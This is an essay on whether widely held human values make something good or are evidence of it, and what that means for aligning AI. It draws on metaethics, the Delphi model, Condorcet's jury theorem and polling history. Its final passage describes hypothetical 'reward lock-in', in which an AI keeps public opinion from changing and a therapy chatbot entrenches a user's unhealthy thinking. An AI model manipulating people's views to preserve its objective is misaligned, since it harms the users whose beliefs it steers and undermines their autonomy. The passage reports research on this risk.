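The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet came close to treating an average as an ideal. Astronomers had learned that repeated measurements of a star scatter around its true position, so averaging them removes much of the error. Quetelet applied the same mathematics to people. In an 1835 book he described an "average man" and claimed that a person with all the average qualities of their time would represent everything great, good and beautiful. He later noted that the chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers varied much as if someone had measured one soldier thousands of times with small errors.

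Every measurement of the star is an estimate of its one position, but the thousands of soldiers really did have different chests, so a broad chest was not a failed attempt at an average one. Likewise, the 26 people in the toy plot who put freedom first are making a mistake only if there is a single right answer that everyone is trying to give, and calculating an average can't establish that there is one.

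Averages may not even be compatible with each other. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot objected in 1843 that averaging the sides of several right-angled triangles generally doesn't produce a right-angled triangle. For example, triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13 average to 4, 8, 9, which isn't right-angled because 4² + 8² is 80 and 9² is 81. Averaging everyone's values might similarly produce a set of values that nobody could live by.

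### What theories of goodness make of the plot

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main positions differ widely on how the most common value relates to what is good.

| View | What makes something good | Role of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subjectivism | The speaker approves of it | None, unless the speaker shares it |
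| Cultural relativism | The speaker's society accepts it | Potentially decisive |
| Ideal observer theory | An informed and impartial observer would approve of it | None |
| Dispositional theories | People would value it under ideal conditions | Matters only if it would survive those conditions |
| Constructivism | It follows from the right kind of reasoning about what to do | At most a starting point |
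| Expressivism | Nothing in the ordinary sense, because "good" expresses an attitude | None |
| Moral realism | Facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks of it | None, though it may be evidence |

For an individual subjectivist, the toy plot shows how many people can truthfully say "care matters most" and how many can truthfully say "loyalty matters most". On this view, the 18 people who chose loyalty are as right as the 34 who chose care. The usual objection is that the view makes disagreement impossible, since each side is only reporting its own attitude.

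Cultural relativism is the view closest to the idea that being widely valued makes something good. The American anthropologist Ruth Benedict wrote in 1934 that the normal is a variant of the concept of the good, because it is what society has approved. But the philosopher Gilbert Harman, also a relativist, argued in 1975 that morality rests on an implicit agreement, in which people intend to behave in certain ways as long as others do too. He used this to explain why people usually think that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. Everyone gains from an agreement not to harm each other, but the rich and strong would gain little from an agreement to help everyone in need. The compromise was a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. If Harman is right, morality depends on bargaining power as well as numbers. A poor majority might want a strong duty to help and not get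 it, so counting how many people hold each value wouldn't reveal the agreement.

Other theories base goodness on the attitudes people would have in better conditions for judging. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, described in 1952, knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine what everyone experiences, and has no personal stake in the outcome. Surveys can only sample real people, who don't meet these conditions.

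David Lewis proposed in 1989 that a value is something we would be disposed to value if we could imagine it as fully as possible. By his account, valuing something means wanting to want it. A thoughtful addict may want a drug without valuing it, because he wishes he didn't want it. A survey of only what people want would miss the difference between wanting and valuing.

Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a sick traveller who craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. If he knew all the facts, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so those are good for him. If 100 travellers were in Lonnie's position, a plot of what they wanted would show 100 for milk and none for clear fluids. Railton's account would recommend clear fluids for all of them. (Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.)

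Constructivists start from people's reasoning instead of their hypothetical desires. T. M. Scanlon judges principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, so one person with a serious enough complaint can defeat a principle that 99 others like. For Sharon Street, what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's own values together with the facts, rather than on how many people share those values.

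Expressivists think that calling cruelty wrong expresses disapproval of it, much as booing does, although modern versions of the view are more sophisticated. A person who learns that 70 people in 100 approve of something can still approve or disapprove of it. Expressivists can use this to explain Moore's open question, because no description of other people's attitudes can settle what one's own should be.

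Only one of these views, a simple form of cultural relativism, clearly supports the premise. Most theories that ground goodness in human attitudes use either idealised attitudes or each person's own. This is reasonable because present attitudes often rest on mistakes like Lonnie's, and even the most common attitude can rest on a widespread mistake.

### The best case for the premise

A defender of the premise could argue that goodness seems to depend on valuing, because it is hard to see how anything could be good or bad in a universe where nothing had ever wanted, enjoyed or cared about anything. No person's valuing has more authority than anyone else's, so when people differ, the value that more of them hold has more authority. The defender could add that nobody has ever met an ideal observer, so a designer who claims to know what one would approve of may just be stating their own opinions,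 whereas anyone can check a survey of present values.

For some things, the premise that being widely valued makes something good is true or nearly true. A gesture is polite in a society because people there consider it polite. A date makes a good public holiday partly because many people care about it. An AI helping to plan a public holiday would be right to treat popularity as part of what makes a date good, not merely as evidence that the date is good for some other reason.

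But the argument doesn't establish that being widely valued makes something good. Even if goodness depends on valuing, it could depend on informed valuing, or on the values of the people affected. Equal authority is a reason to count everyone, not to let the largest group decide what is good for the rest. And politeness depends on approval because it is a convention, whereas a beating hurts whether or not other people approve of it.

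### A cruel majority

Suppose 90 people in a society of 100 approve of beating the other ten, who belong to a religious minority. If being widely valued makes something good, then the beatings are good.

Real majorities have held views of this kind. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, point out that anti-Roma prejudice is common in much of Europe, and that most people in some areas share it. They also mention slavery, which many people in the United States once considered justified.

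A relativist could reply that the beatings are good in that society, while outsiders can still oppose them by their own standards. This deals with outsiders but not with a member of the 90 who begins to have doubts. If she says the beatings are wrong, the premise implies that she is factually mistaken and could correct herself by checking a poll. If 40 of the 90 changed their minds, most people would no longer approve, so the beatings would stop being good even though nothing about the beatings or the victims had changed. By the same reasoning, anyone who opposed slavery when most people accepted it would have been wrong until enough people agreed with them.

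The defender could count all of humanity instead, since most people elsewhere would be horrified. But that gives the right answer only because the rest of the world happens to disagree. By that standard, cruelty would be good if it were popular everywhere.

A more promising reply is that the 90 who approve of the beatings probably value fairness and kindness too, and approve only because they believe lies about the minority. This may often be true, and it lets reformers appeal to values these people already hold. But the reply bases goodness on idealised values, meaning what people would approve of if they knew the truth, and so abandons the premise that being widely valued makes something good.

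Theories based on idealised values handle the case better, though not perfectly. Firth's observer would vividly imagine the victims' pain and gain nothing from the beatings, so it is hard to believe the observer would approve of them. Railton's account of moral rightness gives the victims' interests the same weight as anyone else's. On Street's view, by contrast, a perfectly consistent tyrant who valued only other people's suffering would have reason to cause it. Moral realists can say that the beatings are wrong whatever anyone thinks, but they have to explain what moral facts are and how people find out about them. These problems are serious, but none of them shows that the beatings are good because 90 people approve.

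### Values, goodness and yearning

The phrase "human values" makes it easy to skip the second premise, because people use it both for what humans care about and for what an AI ought to promote. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) tried to separate the two in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*. For Wentworth, people's values are roughly the things they yearn for when they imagine them, such as a great night of dancing, while goodness is whatever people tell each other they should value. Some of these messages, like "don't steal", help nearly everyone, but others, like "respect your elders", seem suspiciously convenient for parents and teachers.

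When people's actual values conflict with the rules they inherited, Wentworth thinks, they struggle to reconcile the two. A gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality usually goes on being attracted to men but may also feel ashamed or alone. Someone who ignores all inherited rules may end up broke, friendless or in prison, so Wentworth advises people to check which rules are useful, drop the rest, and pay attention to their own and other people's actual values.

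Wentworth's distinction is a problem for the first premise as well as the second. A person who rates "helpful" as extremely important on a questionnaire may be reporting a yearning or repeating a message, and the plot would look the same either way. Benevolence might rank high in value surveys partly because people are repeating messages.

However, Wentworth's "goodness" is still a fact about what people say, so the open question applies to it too. A person can ask whether something is good even if everyone tells them to value it, or even if they yearn for it. Wentworth shows that what people are told to value can differ from what they yearn for, but neither is a standard for judging what people value.

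In several replies to *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, people question whether yearning is a good description of values. One commenter sincerely values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of doing their grocery shopping. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, would call what Wentworth describes "desires", and points out that many desires come from other people. For example, a 12-year-old girl may get her taste in clothes from celebrities and older teenagers and still love those clothes. Wentworth agrees that a desire counts as a real value once a person feels it, wherever it came from.

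Another commenter compares the gay man with a heroin addict. Both yearn for something their society condemns, so Wentworth's definitions treat them alike. The commenter suggests that they differ in what they want to want. The addict is right to think he would rather not want heroin, while the ashamed gay man is mistaken about what he wants to want. This is close to Lewis's account and seems an improvement on Wentworth's definitions. A plot of yearnings would give heroin a high score among addicts, most of whom would presumably want an AI to help them quit.

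A commenter asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals. Wentworth answered that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should do it "according to their own values". He thinks people resist this conclusion mainly because they want their own values to be the one true good.

The qualification matters a lot, because it is almost trivially true that people who want above all to torture animals would satisfy their values by doing so. The commenter was worried about whether they should do it in a sense that isn't relative to their values. Wentworth may think there is no such sense, which is a respectable position, but it needs an argument. His follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), has a similar problem. He claims there that people can get the good parts of inherited morality without most of the rest, and a reader asks how anyone would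 pick out the good parts. If the test is yearning, sadists will pick different parts from everyone else.

Wei Dai wrote *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* partly with Wentworth's post in mind. Dai compares new metaethical theories to home-made encryption, which its inventor usually trusts far too much. Dai thinks people are welcome to invent such theories but shouldn't build highly consequential systems that depend on them without extensive review. An AI that defined goodness as majority approval would be such a system, and that definition has already received a good deal of mostly unfavourable review.

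### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released a public demonstration of Delphi, a language model that made moral judgements about descriptions of everyday situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi's answer to "killing a bear" was "it's wrong". It answered that killing a bear to save a child was okay, but killing one to please a child was wrong.

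The researchers presented Delphi as descriptive ethics, which reports what people believe about morality without endorsing it. But its answers were phrased as "it's wrong" rather than "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". A reader who took such an answer as the truth about killing bears was relying on some version of the argument's second premise.

Talat and colleagues argue that a model that produces moral judgements is unavoidably prescriptive, since a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. When developers train it on majority labels, they implicitly treat the average view as correct. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without giving anyone a chance to argue back. They also found that Delphi mixed different kinds of "bad". For example, it labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which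 is unwise but not immoral.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that social scientists use "normative" for behaviour that is common, while philosophers use it for behaviour that is right. Smoking indoors was once normative in the social scientists' sense. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports popular moral views without recommending them. They say that treating the most common opinion as binding requires a further argument, which they don't offer.

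They are right that the same data can serve either purpose. But the World Values Survey publishes percentages labelled by country, so readers can see whose opinions they are looking at, whereas Delphi's users saw a verdict. The researchers also described uses in which that verdict guided action, so the crowd's judgement was no longer just a description, whatever Delphi's makers intended. In one experiment, Delphi chose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories. In a follow-up study, researchers used it to steer game-playing agents towards social norms.

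Delphi's best-known mistakes were failures to predict people's judgements, so they aren't evidence that the judgements themselves were bad. For example, it approved of genocide "if it creates jobs", a view that presumably few if any of the crowdworkers held. A perfect description of the crowd's judgements would have removed this error but kept any prejudice that most of the crowd shared.

One of the team's tests shows how easily "is" and "ought" get mixed up. The researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as a bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, but only 0.2% when "have the right" was changed to "should have the right". The original wording can be a moral claim or a description of the world, and Delphi seems to have sometimes treated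 it as a description. The researchers also used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not popular opinion, to decide what counted as an error, and they accepted that this excluded the opinions of people who support slavery.

According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's public demonstration soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. The institute added a disclaimer to the website within days and later required users to accept terms. It also replaced "Delphi says" with "Delphi speculates", which made the answers sound less certain but didn't show whose opinions they reflected.

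Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi more carefully in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of participants in the United States. They acknowledge that these participants were mainly educated white crowdworkers. The 2021 paper had reported that Delphi gave "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, but the 2025 paper describes the same figure as the rate at which Delphi's predictions matched the crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also stated that Delphi was not ready to be an authoritative guide for people's ethical decisions.

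They also built a hybrid that combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the ordinary test data. They took the general idea from John Rawls, who argued in 1971 that ethics has to work "from both ends", using people's judgements and moral principles to correct each other. They also credit Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in people's moral judgements as the forerunner of Delphi's training. But Rawls was already idealising in that proposal, because he wanted the considered judgements of people who were reasonable, well informed and sympathetic to others, not everyone's first reactions.

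A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* suggests that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models grasped what it means to be good "rather than merely mirroring human values". To test this, researchers would need cases where a model disagrees with most people, and a way to decide who is right without relying on majority opinion. Most existing tests aren't designed for this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that they focused mainly on whether models matched human judgements. If those judgements came from a town where most people approved of discrimination against Roma, a model that objected to the discrimination would get a lower score.

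## Is a majority's judgement evidence of what is good?

If nine out of ten doctors think a lump is harmless, their agreement is a good reason to believe that it is, even though it doesn't make the lump harmless. Moral judgements might work the same way. If so, an AI that disagreed with most people would have some reason to suspect that it was wrong. The strength of that reason depends on how often individuals are right and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

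### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for trusting majorities in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) does, that each person has a 60% chance of being right and decides independently. Three people produce a correct majority if all of them are right or if exactly two are:

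0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

So the group is right about 65% of the time, slightly more often than any member. Larger groups are right much more often, as long as each member is right more than half the time.

| Size of group | Each person right 60% of the time | 51% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |
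| 10,001 | Over 99.9% | 98% | Under 0.1% |

The reason is the law of large numbers. In a big group, the share of people who are right will be close to each person's chance of being right. The majority is therefore almost certainly right if that chance is above half and almost certainly wrong if it is below half.

The theorem also implies that even fairly narrow majorities are overwhelming evidence. If each person is right 60% of the time, every vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every vote against divides them by 1.5. A 60–40 split among 100 people leaves 20 more votes on one side, which multiplies the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Someone undecided about abortion would have to become more than 99.9% sure that the majority was right after seeing one such poll. Hardly anyone would accept that, and rightly, because moral opinions probably don't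 meet the theorem's conditions.

### A right answer, and a fair chance of finding it

The theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), such an answer doesn't require moral realism. For example, if a society constructs its own moral facts, a later vote could still be right or wrong about them. But if calling something good only expresses an attitude, there is no correct answer and the theorem doesn't apply.

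People must also be trying to answer the same question. The 100 people in the toy plot weren't, since each said only what mattered most to them. The theorem could apply if the researcher asked them which of the four values an AI ought to give the most weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Christian List and Robert Goodin with a version for more than two options. In that version, the most common answer in a large enough group is almost certainly correct if each person is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. Under those conditions, a mode of 34% could be very good evidence.

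The next condition is competence, meaning that people must be right at least slightly more than half the time. Prejudice can keep them from meeting it. In a town where most people have grown up with false stories about the Roma, the average resident could well do worse than chance when judging whether Roma families deserve equal treatment, and polling more residents would then make the majority more likely to be wrong.

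*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrary sequence of voters will almost surely fail to give the theorem's result, unless the more rational voters get more weight. Real people aren't an arbitrary sequence, so this doesn't show that they are incompetent, but anyone who relies on the theorem needs evidence that voters are competent rather than assuming it. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* reaches a more favourable conclusion about majorities, but its theorems also assume that voters are on average a little better than chance and that each votes on their own best judgement rather than following a faction.

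Competence is especially doubtful for very specific claims. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, experts may easily recognise that the climate will warm, but not that it will warm by exactly 2.3 degrees. Similarly, people might judge well whether loyalty matters at all but have little idea whether it deserves 18% of the weight in a decision.

### How many independent voters are there?

Independence is the condition that moral opinions most clearly fail to meet. People may have learned their views from the same teachers, scriptures or news reports, and a secret ballot only stops them from copying each other's votes.

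Statisticians can estimate how much this matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's being right, the share of a group of n people who are right varies as much as it would in an independent group of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between any two people's judgements is 0.1, 101 people provide about as much evidence as nine independent people. A million people provide about as much as ten, and adding more makes almost no difference. A majority of about ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time is right only about three-quarters of the time.

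Even this estimate can be too generous when the errors have a single source. Suppose each person follows the same preacher on a random fifth of questions and otherwise judges independently, and that the preacher and the followers are all right 60% of the time. When the preacher is right, 68% of a large crowd will be right (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). When the preacher is wrong, only 48% will be (0.8 × 0.6). So the majority of a large enough crowd is right exactly when the preacher is, which is 60% of the time, the same as a single follower. But the correlation between any two followers is only 0.04, so the formula would treat the crowd as equivalent to 25 independent people, whose majority would be right about 85% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies how models with an opinion leader like this relate to standard measures of correlation.

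A shared upbringing can have a similar effect without any leader. In an example from *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority*, everyone's chance of being right rises or falls together. Suppose a culture prepares its members well for some questions and badly for others, and their chance of being right is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20% and 100%. The average is still 60%, but a majority of any size is right at most 62.5% of the time, because on three eighths of the questions members are more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes more generally that a huge group can be only as reliable as the evidence and influences its members share.

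Agreement between societies with separate histories is therefore better evidence than the same amount of agreement within one society. If a billion people learned a view from one religious tradition, their agreement might be no stronger evidence than that of a few people who reached the view independently.

People also adjust their moral judgements when they learn what others think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Some then saw how the forum's users had split, without any of their arguments, and judged again. People who saw the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgements, compared with 5.3% in a group that didn't see it. They became more confident in 25.9% of the judgements where confidence could still rise, compared with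 8.6% in the other group.

Most people kept their verdicts, and some of those who wavered may have been sensible to do so, since other people's opinions can be evidence. But once people have adjusted to the majority, counting them as separate witnesses counts some evidence twice. Publishing a plot of human values could therefore make the next survey less informative. The pressure to conform is probably stronger when people speak in public. Hill and Garner argue in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a majority is weak evidence when its members use moral statements to look good, because people are very conformist in such situations.

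Discussion also makes people less independent, but it can make each of them more likely to be right by giving them evidence and arguments they lacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, discussion should improve people's accuracy in most cases, although groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow bad leaders.

### Past majorities

Nobody polled Americans about slavery while it was legal, so the evidence about opinion is indirect. The abolitionist Liberty Party won 2.3% of the vote in the 1844 presidential election. This share understates opposition to slavery because many opponents voted for larger parties. Nearly all the voters were white men, and enslaved people could not vote.

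In 1959, Swiss men voted on whether women should be able to vote in national elections, and 67% said no. When they voted again in 1971, 66% said yes.

The longest series of polls is about marriage between Black and white Americans. The figures below come from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), except those for 1978, which come from Gallup's archive.

| Year | Americans who approved |
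|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% |
| 1968 | 20% |
| 1978 | 36% |
| 1997 | 64% |
| 2013 | 87% |
| 2021 | 94% |

People expressed their opposition in votes as well as polls. In 1987, 20 years after the Supreme Court struck down all bans on interracial marriage, 48% of voters in a Mississippi referendum chose to keep the state's unenforceable ban in its constitution.

A defender of majorities could reply that people call these views errors only because today's majority disagrees with them. The 1958 majority would call today's majority mistaken too.

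The majorities of 1958 and 2021 each included nearly everyone, and they contradict each other. Unless the right answer changed between those years, at least one of them was wrong, so an overwhelming majority can be wrong about a moral question. This argument doesn't assume that today's majority is right. A relativist could say that each majority was right for its own time, but then opinion would make the answer correct, and the majority wouldn't be evidence of anything beyond that opinion.

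There are also reasons to favour the later view that don't depend on its popularity. The marriages mainly affect the couples, who want them. The people with the most experience of racial discrimination also approved sooner, with 56% of non-white Americans approving in 1968, compared with 17% of white Americans. And approval rose partly because people changed their minds, not only because older people died. In 1991, no age group's approval was above 64%, but in 2021, 91% of Americans over 50 approved, all of whom had been at least 20 in 1991. None of this is conclusive, since some of those who changed their minds may have adjusted to the new majority, as Chen and colleagues' participants did.

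The most recent majority isn't necessarily the best informed, and opinion doesn't always move in one direction. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report a Gallup poll in which acceptance of same-sex marriage had flattened after more than two decades of growth, while it continued to fall among Republicans. A person who thinks the newest majority is always right would have to change their view of same-sex marriage whenever the polls crossed 50%. Talat and colleagues expect future generations to judge some present views as harshly as people now judge past ones. That seems likely, but we can't tell from it which views those will be.

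These cases can't be used to estimate how often majorities are wrong, because they are famous for being errors. Majorities in 1958 also thought that people should keep promises and feed their children, but those judgements didn't become famous. The cases may be more useful for showing when majorities go wrong. In all three, the people whose opinions counted were mostly judging the claims of a group they didn't belong to, and many of them had status, money or power to lose. This gave the majority a shared motive for error, which the jury theorem can't correct for. An AI should probably give majority opinion less weight when it sees the same pattern in a new case, such as the treatment of farm animals.

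### Better by what standard?

According to the wise crowd justification, an AI should follow many people's ethical views because crowds get better results than individuals. Baum compares a market democracy, which can use many people's insights, with a communist dictatorship. Averaging across humanity might likewise smooth out individual failings. Baum also cites Nick Bostrom's warning that this would backfire if large parts of humanity had "base or evil preferences".

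Baum objects that calling a crowd's judgement "better" requires a standard from outside the crowd, because every crowd does well by its own standard. But picking that standard means choosing an ethical view, which many supporters of social choice wanted to avoid. A utilitarian might find that crowds are good at choosing policies that increase happiness, but must first decide that happiness is what counts.

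This objection is strong against anyone who claims to have shown that crowds are morally wise, but it doesn't show that they aren't. A jury could be reliable even if nobody ever learned whether its verdicts were correct, and so could a crowd judging moral questions. This would be hard to confirm because researchers have no list of moral answers that everyone accepts, whereas they can test a crowd's knowledge of geography against an atlas.

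Partial checks can still show, for example, whether people's judgements contradict each other, depend on false factual beliefs, or change when an irrelevant detail changes. A group whose judgements fail such checks is a poor guide to what is good by almost any standard, though judgements can pass them all and still be consistently wrong.

### Errors that everyone shares

Surveying more cultures can reduce the effect of any one upbringing, but it can't remove influences that all humans share, of which evolution may be the most important.

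Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the worry with an example that they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learns that they hold this belief only because somebody gave them a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to values:

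1. Natural selection strongly shaped human values.
2. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants, whether or not it matches the moral truth.
3. So people's values aren't good evidence of the moral truth.

If the argument works, it undermines the appeal to the jury theorem, because eight billion people with the same pill-induced belief about baobabs are no better evidence than one. Benevolence, which ranked first on average in the value surveys, is an obvious candidate for a similarly shared bias. It concerns the people one is close to, and we would expect natural selection to favour care for relatives and allies even if strangers mattered just as much.

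Some versions of the argument target only certain values, such as egoism, the desire for retribution, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others target all moral values. Dale and Saad think these broader versions are the biggest threat but arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up nearly everything one believes about right and wrong. A common objection is that the same reasoning would also undermine science and philosophy, since evolution shaped the abilities people use in them. The second premise is also doubtful, because cooperation helped people survive, and if it is also part of what makes lives go well, evolution could have led people towards some moral truths indirectly.

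Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial", but point out that an argument doesn't have to be sound to matter. Suppose an AI thinks a majority would be right 95% of the time on some question if people's values track the truth, and 50% of the time if they don't. If its credence that they don't is 0.3, its credence that the majority is right should be

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815

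That is still fairly high, but surveying another billion people wouldn't raise it above 0.85, because a larger survey can't help if people's values aren't evidence of what is good.

But people can use the narrower arguments selectively to discredit whichever common values they dislike. A utilitarian may dismiss people's attachment to their families as a product of evolution and forget that evolution also explains why pain feels bad. Anyone who uses such an argument should explain why it doesn't also discredit their own values.

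### The case for common opinion

Despite these problems, majority opinion seems to be much better evidence in simple cases. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to burn a child for fun. People know from experience what burns feel like, few would gain from believing otherwise, and the agreement extends across societies that have had little influence on each other. Evolution could still be a common cause of the agreement, but a debunking argument against this judgement would need a premise more certain than the judgement itself, and it is hard to think of one.

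The alternative to common opinion is usually the opinion of a smaller group, and small groups that overrode common morality have done terrible things. In 1940 and 1941, Nazi officials and doctors gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people. They worked in secret because they expected ordinary Germans to object. Hitler stopped these gassings after some Germans did, but the killing of patients continued by other means. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge tried to replace family, religion and property with their own ideals, and killed or starved about a fifth of the population in under four years.

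Small groups have also been right. Twelve men founded the committee that campaigned against the British slave trade in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade 20 years later. The Khmer Rouge were also a small group, but the abolitionists had to persuade people, which gave others many chances to point out their mistakes. History is therefore a better argument against imposing unpopular values than against holding them. Dale and Saad recommend a similar caution for AI. They think it should err towards changing its values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a wrong change in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

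Moral philosophers are an alternative to the majority, but they disagree about which moral theory is right. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, roughly a third each favoured consequentialism, deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences) and virtue ethics. These theories often agree on simple cases, but the split suggests that specialists don't have a reliable method for settling hard ones. The philosopher David Estlund raises another objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Even if some people are better judges than others, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by them.

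Whether a small group would judge better than a crowd also depends on how independently the crowd's members judge. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority beats an expert who is right 90% of the time. If they share the uneven upbringing described above, an expert who is right 70% of the time beats their majority, however large the crowd is. So it makes sense to trust a majority most on questions where people have relevant experience, little to gain from a wrong answer, and different reasons for agreeing.

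### Surprisingly popular answers

Researchers can sometimes tell when a minority knows something the majority doesn't, even if they don't know the answer themselves. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people what they think the answer is and how they think others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

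Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to say yes too. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect most others to say yes. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a large majority for yes. The actual majority is smaller, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

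Prelec and colleagues use an idealised model to show why votes and confidence alone aren't enough to identify the correct answer. They compare the Philadelphia question with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
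| Average prediction of how many will say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right. The predictions differ because people have different background knowledge about the two cities. In the model, everyone knows how many people would vote yes if the correct answer were yes and how many would if it were no, but not which answer is correct. Their predictions fall between these two numbers, so the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted.

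In tests on real people, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It cut errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. For art, it corrected a shared habit of guessing low. Professionals know that most works are cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every person. The method in effect classed a work as expensive once about 25% of people thought it was, instead of requiring half.

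The surprisingly popular method could sometimes favour reformers on moral questions, because they usually know that they are in the minority. If Americans in 1958 had predicted on average that 2% would approve of interracial marriage, the 4% who did would have made approval the surprisingly popular answer. But if they had predicted 6%, the method would have chosen disapproval. It would also favour some dreadful views. Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable to torture people for fun, and 1% say yes as a joke or by mistake. If people had predicted 0.5% on average, the method would choose "yes".

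A deeper problem is the model's assumption that opinion would be different if the truth were different. If Philadelphia were the capital, schoolbooks would say so and more people would answer yes. It is much less clear what people would think about interracial marriage if the moral truth about it were different. Many realists think basic moral truths couldn't have been different, and if the debunking argument is right, people's opinions would have been the same whatever the moral truth was. The method can recover knowledge that some people in the crowd already have, but it can't show that any of them have moral knowledge. Prelec and colleagues accept that the method is limited by the evidence available to respondents. They propose it for questions without checkable answers, such as artistic merit and legal disputes, but all 490 of their test questions had known answers.

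A looser use of the idea is more promising. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec summarises the argument roughly as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". A value survey could also ask respondents to predict other people's answers, at little extra cost. Researchers could then ask those who correctly expected to be in the minority for their reasons.

Someone would still have to assess those reasons. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) describes an AI system that tries to do this with comments from the same kind of Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used. In one case, most commenters sided with someone who had called another person a creep and slammed a door on them. The system gave more weight to comments it rated as better justified and less biased. Several of these noted that the person called a creep was autistic, and the system reversed the verdict.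 This approach could pick up a good argument that only a few people had noticed. But because the system has to rate the arguments first, its result is only as good as its standard for a good moral reason. Baum's question about where the standard comes from applies here too.

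## Should the distribution be the AI's goal or one of its inputs?

A developer could make the distribution of values an AI's goal, so that the AI succeeds to the extent that it brings about what people value. Or the distribution could be one of several things that the AI or the developer considers. The difference matters most when values change, as they did when Americans came to accept interracial marriage, which very few approved of in 1958.

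### A plot fixed at one date

Suppose someone had trained a powerful AI in 1958 to act on Americans' values as polls recorded them that year. It would have discouraged interracial marriages and kept doing so as the public came to accept them. It might also have tried to keep opinion from changing, because growing approval would have led to more such marriages.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this "reward lock-in". In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns at the start what a user named Charlie approves of. If Charlie endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept his views from changing.

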